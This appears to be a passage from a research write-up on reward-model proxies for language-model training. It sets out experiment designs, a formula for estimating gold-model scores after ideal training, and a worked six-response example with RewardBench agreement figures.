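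Researchers could combine these approaches by training several proxies on each of the four kinds of label from Liu and colleagues, then using every proxy for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. They would need to compare the policies at equal KL divergence, because the proxies' scores would differ in scale and the same KL penalty would restrain some policies more than others. They could also use a second judge from another model family to check whether any advantage depended on the gold model.

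A preliminary test would not require training any policies. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show how to estimate the result of ideal training by scoring responses from the original policy with both the proxy and the gold model:

expected gold score = average of (gold score × e^(proxy score/λ)) / average of e^(proxy score/λ)

In the example with six responses, suppose all six are equally likely before training, λ is 1, and each proxy gives scores from 5 for its top choice down to 0 for its last. The expected gold score starts at 2.5. Training on the proxy that ranks F first would lower it to 1.6, while training on the one that ranks A first would raise it to 3.6, even though the two proxies are equally accurate. Training on the gold scores would raise it to 4.4.

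The sine formula gives a rough idea of how large an effect to look for. On RewardBench, Liu and colleagues' Llama proxy agreed with the gold model an estimated 80% of the time with binary labels and 86% with oracle probabilities. If the same agreement held on a policy's own responses and the errors were random, best-of-n would keep 81% of the possible gain with binary labels and 90% with oracle probabilities, making the gain about 12% larger.
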